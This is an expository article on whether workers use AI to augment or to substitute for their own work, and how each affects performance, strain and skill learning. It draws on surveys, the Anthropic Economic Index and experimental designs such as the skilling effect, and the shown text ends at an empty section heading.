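# Augmentation and Substitution in Workers' Use of AI: Effects on Performance, Strain and Learning

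## The question and the basic terms

Workers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them do a task, which is called augmentation, or have it do the task in their place, which is called substitution. Economists and psychologists study how each affects what people produce, how tired and stressed they are, and which skills they gain or lose. The same use of AI can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, it may raise an office's output this month but leave its staff less able to work without AI.

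Two hypothetical analysts, Ruth and Owen, work for the same company and have the same AI tool. Each must send management a monthly report explaining why some part of the business went over budget. Ruth works through the figures, settles on an explanation and drafts the report herself. Then she asks the AI to identify weak steps in the argument and numbers that do not support the sentences next to them. She revises the report and sends it. Owen gives the AI the same kind of figures and a description of what management wants. The AI writes the report, and Owen reads it through, checks some of the numbers against the accounts and sends it.

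Suppose management is equally happy with both. Their habits alone don't tell us what Ruth and Owen will be able to do after a year and twelve reports each, or how they will feel about their jobs. Ruth may be the better analyst, but she may also have grown careless in her drafts because she knows the AI will catch the slips. Owen will have spent the year reading competent reports, and he may have put the hours he saved into something harder than report writing. Ruth may be more tired than Owen, since she does all the work she did before and then responds to the AI's criticism. Or Owen may be more tired, if he finds checking prose he did not write both dull and tense.

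### Tasks and occupations

A task is a unit of work, such as reconciling an account or drafting a report, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Ruth and Owen also collect figures, question department heads and present results. Automation, or substitution, means having a machine do a task in the worker's place. Economists who study technology tend to count tasks rather than occupations because a worker can automate one task, as Owen has with drafting reports, without automating the whole occupation.

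Researchers studying the United States can take their list of tasks from O*NET, a government database that describes each occupation by its activities and lists 2,040 of them at a fine level of detail. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used it to survey US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their occupation and saw its ten most important O*NET tasks. They then picked out the tasks they actually perform and, among those, the ones for which they regularly use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The share of workers who used AI for a task they perform was above 20% in about two out of five tasks and never above 70%. People who do much the same work evidently differ a good deal in whether they use AI for it, which makes it easier to believe that they also differ, like Ruth and Owen, in how they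 use it.

Where one task ends and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies that sort people's chatbot conversations into O*NET tasks. One study classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of something larger, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document, and a program that has only the conversation as input cannot identify what the editing was for. Ruth's habit raises the same difficulty. If the task is "prepare the report", she does it with the AI's help, but if "find the faults in a draft" is a separate task, she has handed it to the AI and could get worse at it.

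### Performance with and without the AI

Assisted performance is the quality or quantity of a worker's output while the AI is available. Unassisted performance is the same measure without the AI, and it is the test of skill. Ruth and Owen's manager could measure both by having each of them write reports from fresh figures on two mornings, one with the tool and one without. The same people would grade all four reports without knowing who wrote them or whether the writer had used the tool. Scores from before the tool arrived would also help, because if Owen writes worse than Ruth without the AI, he may have done so all along.

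For some skills, how well workers perform without AI no longer seems to matter. Owen will still have AI next year, probably a better one, just as accountants have calculators. Unassisted performance is more likely to matter where the worker has to check the result. Owen answers for the report, and to notice that the AI has blamed the wrong cause for an overrun, he needs at least some of the knowledge he would have used to find the right one. How much of it he needs, and whether people can learn to check well without ever learning to do the work, are important empirical questions.

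### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the idea that people acquire a skill by practising the task and keep it by continuing to practise. In each attempt they make choices, see from the result which ones were bad, and adjust the next attempt. For example, an analyst who has explained forty budget overruns has probably mistaken a late invoice for a rise in costs at least once, and will look for late invoices from then on, more reliably than if they had only read about them in a manual.

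What people learn by doing depends on which tasks they do. Ruth goes on practising diagnosis and drafting. Owen practises describing what he wants and spotting errors, which are also skills, and his employer may come to value them more. Learning by doing therefore implies that Owen should improve at the tasks he still performs and fail to improve, or get worse, at the one he handed over. It does not imply that he learns less than Ruth overall. If Owen is a recent graduate, he may never learn to explain an overrun, but if he has been writing reports for fifteen years, he could lose the skill he already has, which researchers call deskilling.

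Skill at using AI probably also grows with practice. Bick and colleagues found that workers who have used generative AI for longer use it for more of their tasks. These workers may have made the effort to learn the tool once, on a task where it had clear benefits, and then used it for other work. Alternatively, the keenest people may have started first.

### Job demands and job resources

Many work psychologists start from job demands–resources theory when they ask how people like Ruth and Owen will feel. Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel (2023) review the theory in *Job Demands–Resources Theory*. A job demand is any aspect of a job that requires sustained physical, mental or emotional effort and therefore puts some strain on the person, such as workload, a full inbox or quarrels with colleagues. A job resource is any aspect that motivates people, helps them get the work done, reduces the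 effect of the demands or lets them learn and grow. Standard examples are autonomy, feedback and support from colleagues.

Heavy demands lead to strain because they require extra effort, which uses up energy. If this continues, the person ends up with fatigue, stress and eventually burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism about work. Resources make people more engaged in their work and, as a result, more creative and productive. They also reduce the effect of demands, so the same workload should wear down someone with no say over the day more than someone who can rearrange it. Strain can also create new demands, because tired people concentrate badly and make mistakes that they then have to deal with.

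The evidence for this is extensive but a little uneven. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 57 samples, totaling 37,324 people followed over time. Demands predicted burnout, and resources predicted engagement most strongly. But an earlier review, which also drew on studies that followed workers over time, found its firmest evidence for two resources, control over one's work and support at the workplace, and only limited evidence that workload and job insecurity increase exhaustion. AI's effect on strain may therefore depend as much on who decides how the work gets done as on how many hours it saves.

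The theory also doesn't determine whether AI counts as a demand or a resource. The AI's criticism gives Ruth feedback, which is a resource, but also a list of things to fix by Friday, which is a demand. Owen avoids the effort of drafting against a deadline, but he may also lose the chance to use his skills. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) list that chance as a job resource, alongside autonomy and feedback, in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*. Drawing on earlier research into job design, they argue that technology can increase or reduce each of these resources. It can take over routine work and leave people the skilled part, or it can standardise the work so that they no longer use their judgment.

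### AI at work in late 2026

The most familiar form of workplace AI is the chat assistant, where the worker types a request and gets back text, code or an analysis. The European Commission (2025) reported, from a survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, that people used such tools mostly for writing and translation. Other AI tools are built into software that people already use, such as a button in a word processor that rewrites a paragraph. A third kind, the agent, takes a goal, works through many steps on its own (opening files, running programs, correcting its own errors) and returns a finished piece of work.

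METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well where success is hard to check. When METR had them design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Owen could therefore hand over much more than a draft. An agent could collect the figures, build the spreadsheet and write the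 report, leaving him little to do except judge whether the result is good.

Most workers use AI far less than this. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compiles ongoing survey results, reports that 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week in August 2026, and 16% used it daily. The share of working time that involves AI is smaller still. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites a tracker, based on the same survey series as the study by Bick and colleagues, that put generative AI's share of all US working hours at 6.3% in May. A single adoption figure does not show how widely workers vary in depth of use, meaning how far AI has become part of a person's work.

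### What different kinds of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. They might toss a coin for each of 200 analysts, ask one group to work like Ruth and the other like Owen, and test everybody without the AI after some weeks. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, ambition and everything else at the start. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the way they used the AI caused the difference. However, many experiments are short and use tasks that the researchers invented, and people told to hand over their work may not behave like people who choose to.

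A before-and-after study measures the same workers, or the same workplace, before the AI is introduced and again later. Researchers can use it to follow real work for months or years and to detect a decline in skill. But other things change in the meantime. Owen might get a new manager, or the easy overruns might stop, leaving only the hard ones. Researchers can account for such changes by adding a comparison group that did not get the AI, provided its members resemble the people who did.

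A one-off survey, which questions each person once, can show how common something is and what goes together with what, but not which came first. Reich and colleagues ran one with 2,257 employees and found that those with more autonomy were more likely to use AI. Autonomy may give people room to try AI, or using AI may give people more autonomy. Or seniority may bring both, since directors in the sample rated their autonomy at 4.16 out of 5 on average and analysts at 3.67. Reich and colleagues rightly call their findings associative, not causal.

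Surveys also depend on what people report about themselves. Someone who is having a bad month may rate both their exhaustion and their work worse than an observer would, which can by itself create a link between the two. Self-reports do not always make the link look stronger, though. Bakker and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which the link between burnout and job performance was stronger when researchers used ratings other than the workers' own. Self-reports of skill are a greater concern. Owen can tell a researcher whether he is tired, but he cannot easily judge how well he would write the report without the AI, because he has not tried for a year.

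## Augmentation and substitution

Ruth seems to use AI for augmentation and Owen for substitution. But people use these words to describe a single interaction with the AI, a task, or a whole occupation. AI can do all the work in an interaction and still make the worker's remaining effort on the task more valuable, and the employer may then hire more or fewer people.

### Who does the work in an interaction

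In a single interaction, the distinction between augmentation and substitution depends on who does the work, regardless of its difficulty. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gives the example "Translate this paragraph into French". The AI does all the work but makes few decisions, so Anthropic measures the AI's autonomy separately.

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) instead classifies tasks by who has the authority to decide. A task is augmented when the human decides and the AI contributes, and automated when the AI decides and the human contributes. By that test the AI augments Owen, even though he wrote none of the report, because he decides whether to send it. Asking who did the work is more useful for studying what Owen practises and how tired he gets.

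### Complements and substitutes in a task

At the task level, economists call AI a complement to the worker's effort if an extra hour of effort adds more to the value of the output with the AI than without it, and a substitute if it adds less. In symbols, if Q is the value of the output, e the worker's effort and A the amount of AI, then AI is a complement when ∂²Q/∂e∂A is positive and a substitute when it is negative.

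Suppose an extra hour on a report written without AI raises its mark by 5 points out of 100. Ruth has the AI's list of weak steps, so she knows where to spend the hour and gains 8 points, which means AI complements her effort. Owen's draft from the AI may already be about as good as he could make it, in which case his hour gains 1 point and AI substitutes for his effort. But if the draft gives the wrong cause for the overrun and only Owen would notice, his hour could gain 20 points, and AI would complement his effort even though it wrote the entire report.

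AI can also take over one part of a task and augment the worker in the rest. Before Ruth can explain an overrun, she has to match 4,000 invoices to lines in the budget. Matching them all by hand takes two days, so she usually checks a sample. If an AI matches all of them in ten minutes, it replaces her at matching, but she can then look for the cause with complete data and without spending two days on the invoices first. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about chatbot use, that automating simple tasks can enhance what people can do if they direct the larger piece of work.

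Conversely, AI can make a worker's knowledge less valuable by helping at every step. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm whose junior workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to experts. The AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only someone who knows the subject can catch them. The paper defines automation as AI that works equally well whoever uses it, and augmentation as AI whose results depend on the user's ability. If the firm automates the juniors' work, it hires fewer juniors, and they need to know more because they have to check the AI. If it augments their work, it can hire people who know less, because the AI extends what they can handle. This helps applicants with less knowledge but is less good for juniors whose knowledge used to set them apart.

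It is hard to observe directly whether AI is a complement, because nobody sees what an extra hour of work would have added. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) looked for indirect evidence by comparing work conversations about tasks from higher-paid and lower-paid occupations. In conversations about the higher-paid tasks, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like augmentation than displacement, because people did not do less where the AI did more. But the extra turns could also mean that the AI kept getting a hard task wrong.

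### Demand for an occupation

At the level of an occupation, augmentation means that employers want more of its workers, and substitution means that they want fewer. Suppose a company's analysts spend 1,000 hours a year writing 100 reports, and AI cuts the time per report from 10 hours to 5. If the company still wants 100 reports, it needs only 500 hours of their time, and some analysts may lose their jobs even though AI only augmented their work on each report. If cheaper reports lead the company to order 250, it needs 1,250 hours and has to hire. We can't tell which will happen from the interaction or the task, because it depends on how many more reports the company wants.

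The effect of AI also depends on the other tasks in the occupation. Teachers can prepare lessons faster with AI but still spend as long in the classroom. Anthropic calculated how much this could matter using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With an elasticity of 1, AI use like that of November 2025 would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years. At 0.5, tasks are complements, so the ones AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest, and the gain is only 0.7 to 0.9 points. At 1.5, workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most, and the gain is 2.2 to 2.6 points. A task that holds back the others can become more valuable to the employer. The economist David Autor similarly argues that automating part of a job can raise the value of the person who does the rest.

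So far, employers seem to be responding to AI more by reducing hiring than by laying people off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% in the US occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI automates tasks rather than augmenting workers. People who already have a job may therefore find AI helpful while demand for new entrants to their occupation falls.

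### Measuring how people use AI

The best-known attempt to measure augmentation and substitution is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025. Anthropic samples conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and has Claude sort them into five modes. It groups two of these as automation, its word for substitution, and the other three as augmentation.

In the directive mode, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, as when Owen asks for a report. Its share of conversations has changed the most, rising from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then falling to 32% in November. The website OwnYourAI, which summarizes Anthropic's March 2026 report, lists the February share as 29.4% among people who had signed up at least six months earlier and 38.1% among newer users. The overall share should lie between these two figures.

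Feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and keeps returning with the results, also count as automation. Typically, the user pastes in an error message from the AI's code. Handa and colleagues found that the vast majority of these conversations were about writing and debugging code. Subtracting the directive share from the total automation share leaves about 13% for feedback loops in November 2025, close to the 14% in January.

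Task iteration, in which the user and Claude refine something together, is the most common of the augmentation modes with recent figures. For example, a user might work with Claude to add concrete numbers to a marketing plan. Task iteration drove most of the rise in augmentation in late 2025. In February 2026, according to OwnYourAI's figures, it made up 28.2% of longer-standing users' conversations and 24.5% of newer users'.

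In the learning mode, users ask for an explanation, for example of how neural networks work. In validation, the mode closest to Ruth's habit, they ask Claude to check their own work. Validation was the smallest category in the first sample, and nearly all of it concerned translations. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that both modes had grown slightly. Together they probably made up 25% to 28% of conversations in February, since PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts all augmentation at 53% that month.

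| Claude.ai sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive | Feedback loop (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 10% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | 13% |

The remaining conversations fit none of the five modes.

People may have delegated more in the summer of 2025 and then less, but the changes are small enough that part of them could come from the measurement. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used a Claude model to classify the August conversations and got 49% automation. They got 45% for the same conversations with an older model. That gap is as large as the fall in automation between August and November, and Anthropic changed the classifying model again between those months. The rise in directive use from January to August is more convincing, because Appel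 and colleagues still found a significant rise with the older model, and the rise occurred across a wide range of occupations.

The modes are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop in its June 2026 report is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration is a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then for concrete metrics. It's difficult to see why the email is automation and the strategy is augmentation.

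The Claude.ai figures also include conversations unrelated to work. In November 2025, 46% of conversations were for work, and the rest were for coursework or personal matters. Companies often reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. About three-quarters of API traffic was automation in November, but this figure is also biased because Anthropic sees each request separately and can't detect when a user goes back and forth over several requests. By February, automation in the API data had fallen sharply.

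Whether people use AI for augmentation or substitution depends on the product as well as the task. beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index* reproduces an Anthropic analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, in which 79% of the conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were automation. Anthropic's June report has a clearer comparison because it holds the type of output fixed. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Researchers who look only at chat will probably miss much of the substitution.

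### Counting tasks and counting conversations

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, concluded from the Economic Index data that 78.7% of AI use was augmentation, far above Anthropic's figures of about half. Most of the difference arises because they count feedback loops, 32.5% of their total, as augmentation, whereas Anthropic counts them as automation. Under Anthropic's grouping, their augmentation share would be 46.2%.

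Jadhav and Danve also worked from the patterns of 3,364 types of task, whereas Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose people have 900 conversations about fixing code, 40% of them augmentation, and 100 about understanding a contract, 80% of them augmentation. Of the 1,000 conversations, 440 are augmentation, or 44%. But if each type of task counts equally, the average is 60%. The gap can be large in practice because use is uneven. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks, out of more than 3,000, accounted for 24% of Claude.ai conversations. Counting conversations is better for describing what people typically do with AI, while counting types of task is better for describing how much of the range of human work AI has entered, though it gives a rare task as much weight as a common one.

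### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

Neither method tracks the individual worker. Owen might have one conversation in which the AI collects figures and another in which he argues with it about what they mean, and the Index would count the first as automation and the second as augmentation. Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and their co-authors instead studied how 244 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group used generative AI to work through a whole business case, and sorted them into three groups by how they shared the work with it.

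Cyborgs, 60% of the consultants, worked with the AI continuously, asking for something, challenging the answer, adding material and asking again, until it was hard to separate their part from the AI's. Centaurs, 14%, kept control of the analysis and used the AI for selected pieces, such as rewording a conclusion they had reached themselves. Self-automators, 27%, gave the AI most of the problem and accepted its output with little change. (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) The researchers also reported that the groups differed in what they learned, and that self-automators gained neither AI skills nor knowledge of their field.

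Ruth is a centaur and Owen, in most months, is a self-automator. But a centaur can easily have a conversation that would count as directive under the Index, for example if she asks for a table and then does all the reasoning about it herself. The groups describe how people behaved on one problem at one firm, and the same consultant might be a centaur on a familiar case and a self-automator on a dull one. Because the consultants chose how to work, differences between the groups may also be partly due to differences between the people in them.

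### Whether the two can stay separate

The management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski argued in 2021 that a company cannot rely on only augmentation or only automation for long, which they call the automation–augmentation paradox. At first, nobody understands a task well enough to automate it, so people work on it with the machine, correcting its mistakes and supplying what it lacks. Through this work they learn how the machine could do the task alone, and the company automates it. Later, circumstances change, the automated system starts to fail, and people have to work with the machine again. Automating one task can also lead to augmentation in others, because people still have to do neighbouring tasks, including overseeing the machine, and may want AI's help with them.

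After a year of asking the AI to find weak steps in her reports, Ruth has in effect written a list of what a good report needs. Her company could have an agent write the reports from that list. If the company then moved its accounts to a new system, the agent might misread them, and somebody with Ruth's knowledge would have to work out why. Raisch and Krakowski warn that a company that has only automated may no longer have anyone who can do this.

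Coding gives some support to the first half of the cycle. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding moving from Claude.ai, where people tend to work with the AI, to the API, where use is more automated. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. However, much of this shift reflects the growth of Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API, so it may be better evidence of that product's popularity than of people automating tasks they first mastered in chat. Even if augmentation usually leads to automation, the distinction matters in the meantime, because Ruth gets a year of practice at writing reports that Owen does not.

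### Three hard cases

A worker who edits an AI draft may be using AI to augment their work or to substitute for it. Handa and colleagues point out that people may edit Claude's answers outside the chat, where Anthropic can't see it, so the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured. The AI has replaced the worker at drafting, so what matters is how much of the checking the worker does. Doshi and Moore distinguish checking the output from checking the process that led to it. AI-written code for an economic model may run without errors and still rest on wrong assumptions about how the market works, which only someone who examines the assumptions will discover. An editor who only corrects punctuation has delegated this checking, which is a demanding part of the original task.

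Whether AI substitutes for or complements people who supervise several agents depends on the level of analysis. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August 2026. In each interaction, the agent substitutes for a person by doing the work. But *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. An extra hour of a supervisor's attention therefore lets several agents continue working, which makes AI a complement to that attention. In hiring, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. These three results are compatible, though other workplaces may differ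 because Anthropic sells the agents and uses them far more than most employers.

Augmentation and substitution are hardest to tell apart when a worker accepts an answer they would have reached anyway. A doctor might read an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia, agree with it and start the treatment she would have given without the AI. The treatment is the same either way, but the order of events shows who made the diagnosis. If she studied the X-ray and made up her mind first, she made the diagnosis and the AI checked it. If she read the AI's answer first, the AI made the diagnosis and she checked it, so she got less practice even though she could have done it alone. She may also be wrong about what she would have concluded, since a diagnosis tends to look obvious once somebody has suggested it.

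A hospital could find out whether AI is augmenting its doctors' work or substituting for it by having them record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, in a random sample of cases. It would then look at the cases where the two diagnoses differ. If the doctors are often right in those cases and stand by their view, their effort still adds something. If they switch to the AI's diagnosis nearly every time, the AI is making the diagnoses that the doctors sign.

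## Deeper use, and how to judge whether it helps

A doctor may sign the AI's diagnoses for two patients a month or for every patient she sees. Depth of use can mean how often a person uses AI, how many months they have used it, the share of their tasks they use it for, how much they delegate, or how many agents they supervise. A person can use AI more deeply in one of these ways and not in the others.

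### What deeper use can mean

Frequency is the easiest of these to ask about, but the share of people counted as users depends on how researchers define use. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 63.5% of respondents had used generative AI at some point, 51.8% had used it for work and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. Some surveys don't measure frequency. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey records only whether people use AI at work.

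Claude's longer-standing users delegate less to it than newer users do, as the February figures showed. Anthropic found that their conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often by Claude's assessment, or 3 points more often when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. Longer-standing users may have learned to use the tool better, but people who got poor results may also have quit, and Anthropic can't observe them.

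The share of tasks for which workers use AI depends heavily on the person. Bick and colleagues found that the task accounted for about 11% of the variation in whether workers used AI for it, while the task and the worker together accounted for 44%. The gap between longer-standing and newer users is only 0.43 tasks, compared with the 4.7 tasks an average worker performs. Average weekly hours of AI use among people who use it for work have stayed flat, even as more workers have started. This could mean that use is spreading without deepening, or that established users are using AI more while newcomers who use it less pull down the average.

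Delegation is harder to see from outside. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) distinguish usage from delegation, the decision to transfer responsibility for a task to the AI, which comes before any use. They surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft, and 62% of those who did not manage other people reported using generative AI daily or almost daily. But the product managers differed widely in what they would delegate. One had given the AI a whole newsletter but still answered for its mistakes. Another would not let AI write anything, because the words would no longer be their own.

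The number of agents a person supervises has recently become more relevant. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals. The survey found that agent use had risen sharply in a year, but that most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. Someone with five agents that stop for approval at every step may delegate less than someone with one agent that works unattended all afternoon.

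Suppose Ruth and Owen both started using AI fourteen months ago and now use it every working day. Each has four tasks: collecting figures, questioning department heads, writing the report and presenting the results.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every working day | Every working day |
| Months of use | 14 | 14 |
| Share of tasks | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Delegation | Does each task herself, then asks for criticism | Hands over the figures and the report, then checks some numbers |
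| Agents supervised | None | Two |

Ruth uses AI more deeply than Owen by share of tasks, but less deeply by delegation and number of agents. A researcher who asked only how often and for how many months they had used AI would record no difference between them. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) proposes separate measures of how often people use AI, how many types of task they use it for, and how complex and integrated that use is.

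### A survey of depth in one organisation

In a survey of 2,257 employees of one organisation, published in February 2026, Reich and colleagues measured the frequency and duration of AI use. Respondents rated their frequency from 0 ("on rare occasions") to 5 ("multiple times a day"). For duration, they reported how long AI had been part of their workflow, from 0 (less than a month) to 5 (over two years). The analysis of depth covers only about 1,200 respondents, all of whom used AI.

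They tested how well eight ratings predicted depth. Four were of the job's autonomy, skill variety (how many different skills it requires), task significance (how much it matters to others) and feedback. The other four were of threats from AI, including growth in the worker's tasks and responsibilities. The table gives standardised coefficients for five of the eight. A coefficient of 0.15 means that people one standard deviation higher on a rating were, on average, 0.15 standard deviations higher on depth, with the other seven ratings held equal.

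| Rating | Frequency | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Growth in tasks and responsibilities | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Task significance | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Autonomy | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loss of status or position | −0.06 | −0.09 |

Skill variety is the only rating that clearly predicted both measures of depth. A job that involves drafting, analysis and troubleshooting probably gives people more occasions to use AI than a job with one repeated activity. Autonomy predicted whether people used AI at all, but among users it predicted neither measure of depth, so the factors that lead people to start using AI may differ from those that deepen their use. Reich and colleagues suggest that people in more consequential jobs had been using AI for less time because they are wary of delegating judgment. That is possible, but duration only measures how long ago they started, and they may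 have started later for other reasons.

All these relationships are weak. The eight ratings together explained 2.9% of the variance in frequency and 4.0% in duration. Using all eight ratings to predict how often a worker uses AI would be only slightly more accurate than guessing the average.

The link between duration of use and growth in tasks is the most relevant to whether deeper use helps, but it has at least two explanations. Suppose 60 of 100 long-standing users say that AI has increased their tasks, against 40 of 100 newer users. AI may have added work, perhaps because managers expect more from people who have it. Or people whose jobs were already growing may have turned to AI early to keep up, and now attribute the growth to it. Either explanation could produce these figures, but they have different implications. If AI added the work, starting later might have spared some people the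 extra tasks, whereas taking AI away from people who adopted it because they were busy would leave them with as many tasks and less help.

Respondents rated how much they thought AI had made their jobs grow, but workers can be wrong about the cause, and long-standing users have had more time to notice changes. A one-off survey also can't show whether the growth or the AI use came first. A company could test whether AI causes the growth by giving AI licences to a random half of the people on a waiting list and counting everyone's tasks six months later. Studies that measure workload directly over time can also help.

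Reich and colleagues did not ask whether employees used AI for augmentation or substitution, or measure their performance, wellbeing or learning. They left open whether deeper use is adaptive or maladaptive, and for whom.

### A test for adaptive use

Use of AI is adaptive if it leaves the worker better off than lighter use would, and maladaptive if it leaves them worse off. To test this, we have to specify an outcome, a period, a person and the lighter use for comparison.

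Whether AI use helps depends on the outcome being judged, because it can improve one and leave another unchanged. In Ulloa and colleagues' survey, 81% of the product managers who did not manage others agreed that generative AI often saved them time, but 56% said their work took no less effort. Kemp (2026) similarly reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort. If Owen's AI use saves him five hours a month but leaves him just as tired, it is adaptive for his hours and neutral for his strain.

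The period matters because harms and benefits can appear at different times. Owen saves time on the first report he hands over to AI, but any loss of skill might take a year to show. In some models, output rises for a while as skill falls.

Effects also differ between people, so an average may describe few of them. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week. This group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly. People who use AI in the same way can also differ in how much skill they have to lose.

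Finally, people should compare deeper use with the lighter use they might realistically choose instead. Suppose a report takes Owen 10 hours without AI, 8 hours if AI only collects the figures, and 3 hours if it also writes the report. Compared with no AI, Owen saves 7 hours. But if he would otherwise have let AI collect the figures, handing over the writing saves only 5 hours, and he should weigh those 5 hours against any loss of writing skill.

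We can now replace "Owen's deeper use is adaptive" with the testable claim that, over the next three months, Owen will spend fewer hours on reports if AI writes them than if it only collects the figures. A separate claim, which could also be true, is that after a year of letting AI write the reports, he will be worse at explaining an overrun on his own.

### The skilling effect

Nobody can watch Owen spend the same year twice, so researchers have to compare groups. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, published in July, define exactly what to compare. Their skilling effect is an estimand, meaning a quantity that a study tries to estimate. It is the difference between how well people decide without help after a period of receiving it and how well they would decide if they had never received it. For decision number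 t, they write it as the average across people of

λₜ = Yₜ(1, …, 1, 0) − Yₜ(0, …, 0, 0)

where Yₜ is the outcome of that decision, each 1 is a decision made with help and each 0 is one made without. If λₜ is negative, earlier help has left people worse at deciding alone. If it is positive, they have become better.

Suppose a company randomly assigns its analysts to four groups. Each analyst looks at 50 budget overruns and decides whether a late invoice or a real rise in costs caused each one. At the start, all four groups would get 60% right without AI.

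| AI help on cases 1–49 | AI help on case 50 | Correct on case 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | No | 64% |

The skilling effect is 64 − 70 = −6 percentage points. Wang and Baiocchi define three other effects that we can calculate from the table. The immediate effect of getting help for the first time is 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect, which is what previous experience with the AI adds when people still have its help, is 85 − 80 = 5 points. These two add up to the global effect, 85 − 70 = 15 points, which compares always having help with never having it. A company that measured only the global effect would see that AI improves decisions but miss the fall in unassisted performance.

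A negative skilling effect can occur without anyone losing a skill, although Wang and Baiocchi say that it suggests deskilling. In this example, the analysts who had help improved from 60% to 64%, while those who practised alone improved from 60% to 70%. Testing only the first group before and after would show its 4-point gain but not the further 6 points it would have gained from more practice. To tell whether people lost skill or just learned less, researchers need scores from before people had the AI and a comparison group that never had it.

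The skilling effect also concerns the first decision after the AI is removed. Some of the 6 points might come from the surprise of working alone and could disappear after a few cases. Retesting the same people over the following weeks would show whether the gap lasts.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some people to have help throughout and others never to have it. The rest either start without help and gain it, or start with help and lose it, at different times. Researchers can't estimate the skilling effect without the people who lose help. A common alternative is to randomise each decision, so the same analyst might have help on Monday's case but not on Tuesday's. But if Monday's help affects Tuesday's decision, the unassisted decisions no longer show what people would do if they had never had the AI. Of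 the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

Their mathematics covers a fixed algorithm that recommends one option for a discrete decision. A chat assistant produces long text that depends on what the user asks, and it may adapt to that user over time. The comparison is still useful for Owen if graders score whole reports instead of counting right answers. The company could also add a group that uses AI as Ruth does, since the alternative to Owen's habit is often lighter use rather than no AI.

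### Selection and self-report

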